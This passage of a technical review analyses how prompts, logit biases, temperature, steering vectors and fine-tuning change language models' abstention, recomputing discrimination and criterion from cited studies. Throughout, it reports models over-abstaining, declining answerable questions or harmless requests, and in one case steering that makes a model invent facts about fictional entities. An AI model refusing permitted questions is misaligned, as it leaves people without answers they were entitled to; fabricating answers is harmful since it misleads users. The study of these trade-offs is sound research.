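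With this example, average recall across the 13 models rose from 82.9 to 85.7 percent, and average over-abstention rose from 10.5 to 14.2 percent. Calculated from these averages, d′ falls only from 2.20 to 2.14, while the criterion c falls from 0.15 to 0.00. This is close to a pure shift of the criterion, and it is consistent with the paper's finding that the new abstentions were not detectably concentrated on weak answers.

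The benefits were also less evenly spread than the harms. Over-abstention rose in 12 of 13 models, but recall rose in only seven. One model, LLaMA 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net 55 false answers that the example prevented. The study used only one unanswerable example with a generic explanation, so a different example might work better.

### An abstention prompt on ten tests

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests an abstention prompt as a baseline for a gated steering method. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if a key object is missing from the picture, the question is incoherent, or the answer requires knowledge the picture doesn't supply. It ends, "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." For tests without pictures, the prompt refers to the text instead.

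The experiments used two models that accept pictures and text, LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 2 billion. One test was a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA with an "Unanswerable" option. Three more came from MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each solvable question about a picture with an unsolvable version. In its AAD subset the correct answer is missing from the options, in IASD the options don't fit the question, and in IVQD the question doesn't fit the picture. Qwen also answered text questions from three mathematics sets and from MuSiQue.

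The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the prompt. For unanswerable questions, accuracy equals abstention recall. The combined score for MM-UPD is paired accuracy, the share of questions for which a model gets both versions right. For the other tests, it is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either one is low.

| Model and test | Answerable | Unanswerable | Combined score |
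|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 37.5 → 6.1 | 33.2 → 93.8 | 35.2 → 11.5 |
| LLaVA, AAD | 81.1 → 75.7 | 32.3 → 56.1 | 24.6 → 37.7 |
| LLaVA, IASD | 78.8 → 73.8 | 65.3 → 87.2 | 37.2 → 50.5 |
| LLaVA, IVQD | 76.3 → 63.0 | 78.1 → 97.1 | 53.4 → 52.3 |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 43.4 → 43.0 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 19.5 → 23.7 |
| Qwen, AAD | 88.3 → 87.9 | 46.9 → 49.9 | 37.7 → 38.9 |
| Qwen, IASD | 85.5 → 85.3 | 65.1 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 55.6 |
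| Qwen, IVQD | 86.8 → 86.0 | 44.2 → 63.0 | 31.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 71.3 → 67.5 | 71.0 → 82.4 | 71.1 → 74.2 |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 48.3 → 36.0 | 83.3 → 90.9 | 61.1 → 51.6 |

In all ten rows, the prompt raised accuracy on unanswerable questions and lowered it on answerable ones. The most extreme result was LLaVA's on UNK-VQA, where the prompted model declined to answer nearly every question. That result fits Hasanov and colleagues' description of abstention prompting as a "coarse global control".

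The combined score nevertheless rose in seven of the ten rows. On IASD, Qwen's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on unsolvable questions and fell by only 0.2 on solvable ones. On IVQD, it rose by 18.8 points on unsolvable questions and fell by 0.8 on solvable ones. LLaVA's paired accuracy rose by about 13 points on both AAD and IASD. Its average paired accuracy across the three MM-UPD subsets rose from 38.4 to 46.8 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two figures don't overlap.

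### Whether a misplaced threshold explains the results

The prompt's mixed results could all come from a uniform shift in the abstention threshold, because the effect of such a shift depends on where each model's threshold starts.

The results on the three mathematics sets fit this account, because Qwen's harmonic mean rose less where the model had already declined more of the unanswerable questions. It rose by 6.7 points where the model had at first declined 54 percent of them, by 2.8 points where it had declined 69 percent, and by 0.7 points where it had declined 90 percent. On MuSiQue, where the model started at 83 percent, the score fell by 9.5 points. The starting rate alone can't explain why Qwen did so much worse there than on the mathematics set where it started at 90 percent.

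We can't tell from the accuracies whether d′ changed, because they don't include the over-abstention rate. On the mathematics sets, the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on answerable questions by 3.8 points. Suppose that whole drop came from new abstentions, and the prompt caused no other new abstentions on answerable questions. Then d′ rose by 0.09 if over-abstention went from 5 to 8.8 percent, but fell by 0.10 if it went from 2 to 5.8 percent.

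For LLaVA, Hasanov and colleagues also ran a more direct test, adding a fixed bias to the logit of the abstention option at eight strengths from 0.5 to 10. A fixed bias acts like a change of threshold, so the results at different strengths show what changing the threshold can achieve. A prompt that only shifts the threshold should do no better.

| Combined score for LLaVA | No change | Best fixed bias | Abstention prompt |
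|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 38.0 (bias 2) | 11.5 |
| AAD | 24.6 | 37.6 (bias 4) | 37.7 |
| IASD | 37.2 | 43.5 (bias 1) | 50.5 |

On UNK-VQA, the prompt behaved like a bias that was much too strong. It gave accuracies of 6.1 percent on answerable questions and 93.8 percent on unanswerable ones, almost on the line between the results for a bias of 5 (9.2 and 88.4) and a bias of 7 (0.8 and 99.2). LLaVA's initial threshold for abstaining was somewhat too high, since a bias of 2 improved its score, but the prompt moved the threshold far past the best setting.

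On AAD, a fixed bias could match nearly all of the prompt's gain in paired accuracy, and a bias of just 1 raised paired accuracy to 37.5 percent. A misplaced starting threshold is therefore enough to explain the improvement in that score. The prompt has a larger advantage when accuracy on solvable and unsolvable questions is considered separately, because a bias strong enough to match its accuracy on unsolvable questions would have lowered accuracy on solvable ones by about nine points more than the prompt did.

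The threshold account doesn't explain the results on IASD. The best bias, even when chosen using the test results, scored seven points below the prompt. A bias of 5 reached about the same accuracy on unsolvable questions as the prompt, 87.7 percent, but its accuracy on solvable questions was only 60.1 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the prompt. Here a fixed instruction seems to have helped the model choose which questions to decline. It may have made LLaVA check the question against the options more carefully, although the experiment didn't test this.

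The starting threshold also can't explain why the prompt's effect varied so much between tests. LLaVA's accuracy on unanswerable questions started at almost the same level on UNK-VQA and AAD, but the prompt raised it by 61 points on UNK-VQA and 24 on AAD. One possible reason is that the prompt asks for the word "unanswerable", which is the label of the abstention option in UNK-VQA, while the corresponding option in AAD says "None of the above".

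Hasanov and colleagues did not publish a similar range of biases for Qwen, so its large gains on IASD and IVQD could come from a better threshold, better discrimination or both. On the mathematics sets, they also tried rejecting answers with a low average log-probability. This gave accuracies of 69.0 percent on answerable questions and 84.4 percent on unanswerable ones, both slightly better than with the prompt. The model's own confidence was therefore enough to reach the balance between the two that the prompt achieved.

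### A fixed bias that seemed to reduce abstention

In their main comparison, Hasanov and colleagues used separate validation data to choose one strength for the logit bias. For LLaVA, this raised paired accuracy on AAD and IASD and slightly improved the balance on UNK-VQA. On IVQD, however, accuracy on unsolvable questions fell from 78.1 to 59.3 percent, and paired accuracy from 53.4 to 39.6 percent.

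The chosen bias pushed the model toward abstention, since the appendix lists only positive biases and the figures in the main comparison match those for a bias of +1. A negative bias, which would make the model abstain less, therefore can't explain this result.

A positive bias shouldn't be able to cause such a drop. If the abstention option already has the highest logit, adding to it leaves it the highest, so the model should still decline every question it declined before. Yet accuracy on unsolvable questions had already fallen to 56.3 percent at a bias of 0.5. It then rose steadily with the bias, as expected, to 77.3 percent at 5 and 98.8 percent at 10.

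The break between no bias and the smallest bias suggests that something else differed between the runs, such as the prompt format or the option that received the bias. Hasanov and colleagues don't explain it. The IVQD figures are therefore poor evidence about what a fixed bias does, and they can't be used to judge the abstention prompt on that subset. The other three tests show no such break, but their scores still fluctuate. Paired accuracy on AAD, for example, falls from 37.5 percent at a bias of 1 to 33.3 at 2, then rises to 37.6 at 4, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

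### Temperature

Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a change of payoffs in a human perception experiment, which makes people more or less willing to report a signal without affecting how well they perceive it. If so, raising the temperature should move the criterion but not change discrimination.

In a study with preregistered predictions, Cacioli collected 168,000 answers to 8,000 factual questions. The study used the average log-probability of an answer's words as evidence that the answer was correct. It did not measure abstention directly, but many abstention methods make a model decline to answer when such a score is low.

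At a temperature of 0.1, the criterion was about −2.9, meaning that nearly all answers, right or wrong, had high probabilities. At 2.0, it rose to about −1.4 in the condition that changed most. But AUROC rose by far more than the maximum of 0.016 that Cacioli predicted, so changing the temperature does more than shift the criterion. The comparison with payoffs fails because changing the temperature alters the answers themselves, while changing the payoffs leaves the stimulus the same.

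In a further check, Cacioli fixed the text of the answers and measured the probabilities that the models gave them. These probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from the models' own wrong answers, but clearly distinguished them from wrong answers picked at random. The models' errors are fluent, so an answer's probability reflects how natural it sounds as well as whether it is true. An abstention rule that relies on this probability will miss some confident errors at any temperature.

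For a model that abstains with a single token, temperature also has a different effect from a logit bias. The model in the earlier example samples its replies and abstains with a probability of 0.02 on every answerable question and 0.40 on every unanswerable one. If it has only two possible replies, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these probabilities to about 0.13 and 0.45. Recall barely rises, over-abstention grows sixfold, and d′ drops from 1.80 to 1.02. If the probability of abstaining starts above one half, the same change lowers it, for example from 0.90 to 0.75. If the model always gives the more probable reply instead of sampling, temperature has no effect on its decisions.

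## Experiments that add a direction to the activations

A steering vector is added partway through a model's layers, so the later layers could in principle respond differently to answerable and unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They found directions that separate the two kinds of question well, with a classifier using them reaching F1 scores of 75.9 to 96.4 percent. But when they added the same directions to the activations for every question, the models declined to answer almost all of them, including the answerable ones.

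### How to find a direction

Lavi and colleagues used two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and four datasets that pair questions with passages: SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, RepLiQA and Natural Questions. People wrote RepLiQA's documents on topics absent from the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Natural Questions contains real users' questions, and its unanswerable versions replace the right Wikipedia paragraph with a similar one from the same article. From each dataset, they drew 1,200 questions for finding directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, with half of each group unanswerable.

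Lavi and colleagues instructed the model in every prompt to check whether the passage contains the answer and to reply "unanswerable" if it doesn't. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the reply. The model processes these tokens after the whole passage and question, so the researchers recorded the activations there, at every layer. For each layer and token, they subtracted the average activation on answerable questions from the average on unanswerable ones to get a candidate direction. If an activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones, the direction would be (2, 0). Averaging cancels out most of what varies from one question to the next and leaves whatever differs consistently between the two groups.

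To choose among the candidates, they added each one to the activations at its own layer and token, and measured how likely the model then was to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If p is that probability, the candidate's score is the average over the validation questions of

log [p / (1 − p)]

which is the log-odds of abstaining. The highest-scoring candidates came from the middle of each model: layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

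### The direction as a classifier

The classifier projects each activation onto the chosen direction, which is scaled to length 1, and compares the result with a threshold that Lavi and colleagues set on the validation questions. The F1 scores of 75.9 to 96.4 percent are for test questions from the dataset that supplied the direction, and each is the average of the F1 for answerable questions and the F1 for unanswerable ones. Gemma on MuSiQue had the lowest score and Llama on RepLiQA the highest. AUROC on the validation questions ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

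Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified questions by hand. They found that 26 had wrong labels and attributed 53 of the errors to the direction. Adding a second direction from another layer and token hardly helped.

A logistic-regression probe did slightly better than the direction on the dataset it was trained on, but on other datasets its recall fell by 30.2 percent on average, compared with 7.4 percent for the direction.

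When the direction failed on a new dataset, the cause was often a poorly placed threshold. With Llama's direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0, the classifier labeled 97.9 percent of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but also 83.6 percent of its answerable ones. Choosing a new threshold on MuSiQue's validation questions, without changing how the direction ranked the questions, lowered these rates to 76.7 and 22.8 percent and raised the average F1 from 48.6 to 77.0.

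### The direction as an intervention

To test steering, Lavi and colleagues added α times the length-1 direction to the activation at the chosen layer and token, with α between −2 and 2. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was an abstention. In every dataset and both models, abstention rose sharply with α on both answerable and unanswerable questions. At α = 2, the average abstention rate was 96.8 percent on unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent on answerable ones. At α = −2, it was 19.4 percent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 percent on answerable ones.

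A fair comparison also needs the rates without steering. Lavi and colleagues give recall and average F1 for the unsteered models, and on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question these two figures determine the over-abstention rate. With recall R and over-abstention rate F,

average F1 = R/(1 + R + F) + (1 − F)/(3 − R − F)

For Gemma on Natural Questions, for example, a recall of 0.790 and an average F1 of 0.808 imply an over-abstention rate of about 0.17.

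The table shows averages over both models and all four datasets. The over-abstention rates in the first two rows come from this formula, and d′ and c in every row are calculated from the average rates.

| Setting | Abstention on unanswerable | Abstention on answerable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the "unanswerable" instruction | 37.7% | 4.5% | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Prompt with the instruction | 63.9% | 13.7% | 1.45 | 0.37 |
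| With the instruction, α = −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| With the instruction, α = 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.19 | −1.76 |
| Classifier that reads the direction | 82.7% | 16.5% | 1.92 | 0.02 |

Steering with α = −2 raised the criterion by more than one unit and lowered d′ by about a quarter of a unit, so it mostly made the models more willing to answer. At α = 2, the criterion moved about twice as far in the other direction, and almost no measurable discrimination remained. A fixed vector would be expected to have these effects because it shifts every question's projection by the same amount. The classifier does much better with the same direction because it measures each question's projection without changing it.

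The first two rows are evidence for plain prompts. The instruction barely changed d′ but raised the average F1 from 62.0 to 73.9 percent, because the models had been declining too rarely. The average F1 rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and fell only for Llama on MuSiQue, from 76.1 to 69.6 percent.

A vector of moderate strength might bring similar gains on some datasets, but no single strength would suit all of them. With the instruction but no steering, Llama declined 42 percent of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions and almost none of its answerable ones, so steering toward abstention should help there. On MuSiQue, it already declined 89 percent of the unanswerable questions and about 48 percent of the answerable ones, so the same steering would do harm.

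The extreme values of α are also very large steps, at least for Llama. Its projections run from roughly −2 to 2, so adding 2 moves a question from the middle of the range to the top. Gemma's classification thresholds lie between about 14,000 and 40,000, so a shift of 2 is less than 0.02 percent of the threshold. An added vector of length 2 seems too small to have changed Gemma's behaviour so much, so the strengths for Gemma are probably on a different scale. The same α may therefore not be an equally large step in the two models.

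### Judge errors near 0 and 100 percent

The drop in d′ to 0.19 depends on very few replies. If steering had only moved the threshold and left d′ at 1.45, an over-abstention rate of 95.2 percent would have gone with a recall of about 99.9 percent. The measured recall was 96.8 percent, so the apparent loss of discrimination comes from about three in every hundred unanswerable questions.

Errors by the judge could have produced a gap of that size. If GPT-4o mini mistook 3 percent of abstentions for answers and made no other errors, the true abstention rates would be 99.8 and 98.1 percent, and d′ would be about 0.8. At α = −2, if the judge counted 1.5 percent of real answers as abstentions, the true rates would be about 18 and 0.5 percent, and d′ would be 1.7 instead of 1.2.

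Lavi and colleagues checked the judge by hand, and it classified all 50 replies correctly. But only 25 of those replies were abstentions, and a judge that misses 3 percent of abstentions would get all 25 right nearly half the time. The exact value of d′ at α = 2 is therefore unreliable. The practical result does not depend on that value, because a model that declines about 95 percent of answerable questions is of little use however well it distinguishes them from unanswerable ones.

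### A selection score that rewards over-abstention

The way Lavi and colleagues chose their directions may have made their steering results worse. They scored each candidate vector by the log-odds of abstaining, averaged over all 800 validation questions, 400 of which are answerable. A vector that makes the model more likely to decline answerable questions therefore raises its score as much as one that does the same for unanswerable questions.

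Suppose a blunt vector raises the log-odds by 4 on every question, while a selective one raises them by 6 on unanswerable questions and leaves answerable ones unchanged. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average rise is 4 for the blunt vector and 3 for the selective one, so the blunt one scores higher. Subtracting the average rise on answerable questions from the average rise on unanswerable ones would instead give the blunt vector 0 and the selective vector 6.

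The score also favours long vectors, because Lavi and colleagues added each candidate vector at its full length during selection and rescaled it only afterwards. A layer where the two group averages lie far apart produces a longer vector, which changes the activations more, whether or not its direction is more specific to unanswerability.

The experiment was mainly meant to find a direction that can be used to detect unanswerability and that causally affects abstention, and none of this is a flaw for that purpose. But the experiment doesn't show that every fixed vector would be equally unselective. The candidates may have included a more selective one, but the score was not designed to find it.

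### What a difference of averages picks up

Subtracting averages captures every consistent difference between two groups of questions, including differences unrelated to whether an answer exists. A forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, warns that a direction for unanswerability could instead reflect a correlated property such as plausibility.

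*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the difference of averages in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with the direction that a trained probe uses to tell refusals from wrong answers. The two directions differed, and the difference of averages also reflected the topic of the questions and how current the information in them was. The probe had a problem too. Nearly all of the model's refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe was detecting that opening before the model had written it.

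The direction that Lavi and colleagues chose could be ambiguous in a similar way, since they selected it for making the token "un" more likely. A vector that represents the answer's absence from the passage could score highly, but so could one that makes the model begin its reply with "un". The direction partly transfers to questions without passages, in SelfAware and CREPE, which is some evidence that it represents more than the wording of one reply.

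### Separate directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tried to remove irrelevant differences by building pairs of questions that share a template and differ only in the part that should trigger abstention. They made pairs for each of the three reasons for abstention in the survey by Wen and colleagues.

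- For ambiguity, one question asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and its twin leaves out the year, so that it could mean more than one film.
- For missing knowledge, one question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its twin asks the same about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*.
- For safety, a harmful instruction has a harmless twin of the same form.

The language model Kimi-K3 wrote and checked the pairs. Itai and colleagues computed one direction from 64 pairs for each reason, scaled it to length 1, and added or subtracted it at each layer of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer open model running in reasoning mode. They tested the interventions on 128 other pairs for each reason and generated every reply three times.

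The effects were clearest at a strength of 16 in the middle layers. Adding the matching direction raised recall for ambiguous questions and for questions about invented things, but it also raised the over-abstention rate for all three reasons for abstaining. The model already refused every harmful request in the test, so adding the safety direction could only cause new refusals of harmless ones. Subtracting a direction lowered recall for all three reasons.

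Random vectors of the same length produced no clear trend in either rate, although Itai and colleagues ran that comparison only once. A large disturbance alone therefore does not explain the increase in over-abstention. At a strength of 32, however, more than a tenth of the replies in some settings broke down, for example into repetition.

Itai and colleagues compared their direction, which came from carefully matched pairs of questions, with directions from unmatched collections, such as ambiguous and clear questions on unrelated topics. The matched pairs, which remove irrelevant differences, gave directions with larger effects on both recall and over-abstention. It is hard to say whether selectivity, as measured by d′, rose or fell, because they picked the layer with the largest effect separately for each rate when comparing strengths. A recall and an over-abstention rate at the same strength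 can therefore come from different layers and shouldn't be combined to calculate d′.

Individual replies show that a vector can change a model's reasoning as well as its final wording. In response to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model produced the claim that Senator Robert S. Dole had introduced one in 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, its reasoning included the point that there were several pieces of legislation, and its reply requested clarification about which one the user meant. The vector seems to have helped the model detect a real defect in the question, but the higher over-abstention rate means that it also made the model decline some clear questions.

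Itai and colleagues produced the opposite error by subtracting the knowledge direction. When asked about the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the unsteered model replied that it had no information about the team. With the direction subtracted, the model placed the team in a real league and dated the no-hitter June 15, 2023.

Lavi and colleagues used unanswerable questions about passages, while Itai and colleagues used questions without passages, different models and different ways of choosing the layer. Both found that a fixed vector raises abstention on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. The selection score is therefore less likely to be the only reason the vector affects both, although Itai and colleagues also looked for layers with large effects and did not search for a selective vector. They tested only one other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,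 and both models are small.

### Whether a small overlap explains the cross-effects

Steering along the direction for one reason to abstain also affected abstention for other reasons. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the unsteered Qwen3-4B replied that no such country exists. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the ambiguity direction, the model still called Pineworth fictional, but said it came from a series of novels by Stephen R. Donaldson and credited him with the anthem. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed recall on questions about invented things but had no effect on safety refusals, while steering along the knowledge or safety direction affected both of the other groups.

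Itai and colleagues explain this by a component that the directions share, and measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the most effective layers, the cosines were:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and safety | 0.190 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 |

These values are small but probably not due to chance. The activations have 2,560 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, so two unrelated directions taken from a model may overlap more than random ones do.

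The cosine between the ambiguity and knowledge directions is only 0.163, but adding 16 units of the ambiguity direction still adds about 2.6 units (16 × 0.163) along the knowledge direction. Itai and colleagues tested strengths of 2 and 4 directly and saw noticeable effects even from small amounts of a matching direction. So the overlap is large enough to explain at least part of the cross-effect on questions about invented things.

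The uneven effects are harder to explain, since the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one comes first. Different starting points could be responsible. At a strength of 16, the overlap between ambiguity and safety amounts to a push of 1.5 units. That may change nothing for requests that the model refuses by a wide margin, but be enough to change its response to ambiguous questions that it only just declines.

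Two directions can also affect the same behaviour without overlapping. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining are half the first number in the activation plus half the second. Adding 16 to either number raises the log-odds by 8, although the two vectors are perpendicular. The cosine between two vectors doesn't measure how each one affects the computation that decides whether to abstain. To test whether the overlap causes the model to invent answers about places like Pineworth, one could remove from the ambiguity direction its part along the knowledge direction and steer with the rest. If the model still invented answers, the overlap could not be the cause. Itai and colleagues did not run this test.

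### Much larger overlaps in another study

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap. They built 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in the same form. In each set, one request concerns something invented or unverifiable, another concerns something real but sensitive, and the other two are harmless, answerable controls, one for each. In a typical set, all four requests ask how to find the phone number of a person or organization. The cosine similarity between the directions for missing knowledge and for safety was between 0.70 and 0.79, both in three instruction-tuned models and in versions that they trained further on both kinds of refusal.

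Differences in method could account for much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.7 or more. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models refused both problem requests and answered both controls. Their directions therefore contrast requests the models refuse with requests they answer, and include any general signal of being about to refuse. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by whether the model should abstain, regardless of whether it did. Son and colleagues also matched the topic across knowledge and safety, while Itai and colleagues used separate sources of questions for each reason to abstain. The figures of 0.70 to 0.79 come from the layer where the two directions agreed most.

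Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of 1. This is not further evidence, because it follows from the cosines. The shared direction lies halfway between the two, so a cosine of 0.75 gives the shared part a length of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94. Even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

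The transfer of probes between the two kinds of refusal is more informative. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate sensitive requests from their controls, and it was 80 to 86 percent accurate on the requests about unknown things. A probe trained on the requests about unknown things was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the sensitive ones, where guessing gives 50. If the two kinds of refusal shared everything, both transfers should have worked equally well.

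Differences between the two kinds of refusal were prominent mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues identified the words that the directions in those layers make more likely. The part shared by both kinds favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the contrast between them separated words such as "presently" from words such as "legal" and "privacy". On their account, a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it.

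Such a shared commitment would help explain why steering is so indiscriminate. Adding a vector along it would make the model more likely to refuse for any reason, or for none. When Son and colleagues added either direction, refusals of the harmless controls generally rose, by a large amount in the further-trained Llama model and by less in the further-trained Qwen and Gemma models. They tested only controls, so their results show the effect on over-abstention but not on recall.

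Adding the type-specific parts instead changed the reason given in the reply, toward uncertainty in one case and toward safety in the other. A vector can make a refusal sound more like an admission of ignorance without improving the choice of which questions to decline.

Other work also finds that different kinds of refusal have both shared and separate parts. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026), a workshop paper that Itai and colleagues cite, likewise applied steering to safety refusals and to missing knowledge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer or treated the model as a person. Refusals of these three kinds persisted at rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent without the safety direction,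 so they must depend on more than safety.

Joad and colleagues then steered a model along each of the 11 directions, at strengths from weak to nearly saturated. The directions were geometrically distinct and produced different styles of refusal. The direction for incomplete requests, for instance, produced short expressions of confusion. But according to a summary by Itai and colleagues, every direction gave a similar trade-off between correct refusals and refusals of requests the model should have answered. Joad and colleagues attribute this similarity to a core of features that all the kinds of refusal share.

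## Experiments that train models to abstain

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples. Unlike prompts and steering vectors, it changes the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned during training, and the change from each example depends on the question in it. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it can also teach a general habit of declining.

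### What one training example changes

A very simple model shows both effects. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining are w·x + b, where x is a list of numbers describing the question, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a reply to each question, and training makes that reply more likely. Let y be 1 if the supplied reply is an abstention and 0 if it is an answer, and let p be the model's current probability of abstaining. One step of standard training adds η(y − p)x to w and η(y − p) to b, where η is the step size. The log-odds for any other question, x′, then change by

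η(y − p)(1 + x·x′)

The 1 in the bracket comes from b. It is the same for every question, so it acts like a fixed logit bias. The term x·x′ lets the model learn a distinction, because it is large for questions similar to the training question and small for unrelated ones.

If every training reply is an abstention, b keeps rising. If some are answers, b settles where the upward and downward updates cancel, which happens when the model's average probability of abstaining on the training questions equals the share of training replies that are abstentions. The mix of replies therefore sets the overall rate of abstention, but not how selective the model becomes. A model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones will abstain with that same probability on every question, while a model that can will abstain often on some and rarely on others.

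### Labels for what a model doesn't know

To train a model to abstain, researchers first need to find out which questions it can't answer correctly. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. For each question, they then wrote a training text containing the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model was sure, and either "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

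The method made models more selective in several tests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The fine-tuned models were much more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than ordinary models were on all the questions. The original models also did well on those chosen questions, so the fine-tuned models had mostly chosen questions they could already answer before the fine-tuning.

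Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold and is high when correct answers come before wrong ones. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gain was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU topics it had trained on, where average precision rose from 51.9 to 68.9. But average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure discrimination alone.

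The labels are noisy because each depends on a single answer. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and the question will then be labeled "sure" even though the model doesn't know the answer. The smallest model scored about 25 on MMLU with either kind of training, which is close to chance, so its labels probably contained little information.

A variant of R-Tuning labels training questions without using correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and Zhang and colleagues measure how much the answers vary. The half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "I am unsure". This variant generally had higher average precision than the original method. Half of its training examples also express uncertainty, regardless of how much the model knows.

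### Similar questions with opposite labels

When training labels are based on a model's own mistakes, nearly identical questions can get different labels. A model might correctly name the club a minor footballer played for but get his birth year wrong. The training data then pairs the question about his club with an answer and the question about his birth year with "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions in much the same way.

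Suppose we apply the update formula with a step size of 1 to a model that starts with a 10 percent chance of abstaining on any question. Each question's description has length 1, and the two descriptions have a dot product of 0.9. We train the model for one step on the birth-year question, with "I don't know" as the reply, and then for one step on the club question, with the correct club as the reply.

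| Question | Before | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year (trained to abstain) | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Club (trained to answer) | 10% | 38% | 22% |
| Unrelated question | 10% | 21% | 16% |

The model is now more than twice as likely to decline the question about the club, even though it had answered that question correctly and had just been trained to answer it. Longer training can separate the two questions, but only by using the few details that differ between their descriptions. Until then, the "I don't know" labels increase over-abstention on questions that resemble the ones the model got wrong.

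Later methods try to choose or weight the training examples better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes two such methods by Zhu and colleagues. One modifies the data according to what the model knows and analyses how training unfolds. The other selects and weights examples using gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters. But according to a review of earlier work in *Abstain-R1*, teaching models to abstain on questions beyond their knowledge made them more accurate on the questions they still answered and less accurate over all questions.

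### How far refusal spreads to related topics

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, directly measured how refusal spreads between related questions. They made models avoid chosen harmless topics, such as rivers. The models could have answered questions about these topics, so the task differs from recognizing unanswerable questions. The topics came from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "the Nile is a river" and "a river is a body of water".

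A model made to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. Vasisht and colleagues use "generalization" for the share of questions about subtopics that the model refuses, and "specificity" for the share of questions about neighbouring and broader topics that it answers. Generalization corresponds to recall, and specificity to 1 minus the over-abstention rate.

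The study compared two kinds of prompt, two kinds of fine-tuning, and steering. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,920 examples for each topic. To limit over-refusal, these included five ordinary answers for every refusal. The second kind of fine-tuning added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. Steering was applied selectively, using a separate vector to detect first whether the question was about the forbidden topic.

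The gap between generalization and specificity averaged 26 to 47 percentage points for prompting and steering but only 10 for supervised fine-tuning. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off, but the gap measures only how close the two rates are. A model that refuses half of all questions at random has a gap of zero, even though its refusals don't depend on whether a question is answerable.

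The next table covers the four open models that were tested with every method. The values of d′ and c are calculated for each model from its two rates and then averaged.

| Method | Generalization | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54% | 79% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 72% | 67% | 1.35 | −0.11 |
| Conditional steering | 61% | 86% | 1.40 | 0.43 |
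| Supervised fine-tuning | 79% | 69% | 1.34 | −0.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 46% | 85% | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Supervised fine-tuning and conditional steering discriminate about equally well. They differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, since the fine-tuned models refuse more questions of every kind. The smaller gap therefore reflects a better-placed threshold rather than a better choice of which questions to refuse. Fine-tuned models still refused 31 percent of questions about neighbouring and broader topics, even though their training data had five ordinary answers for every refusal.

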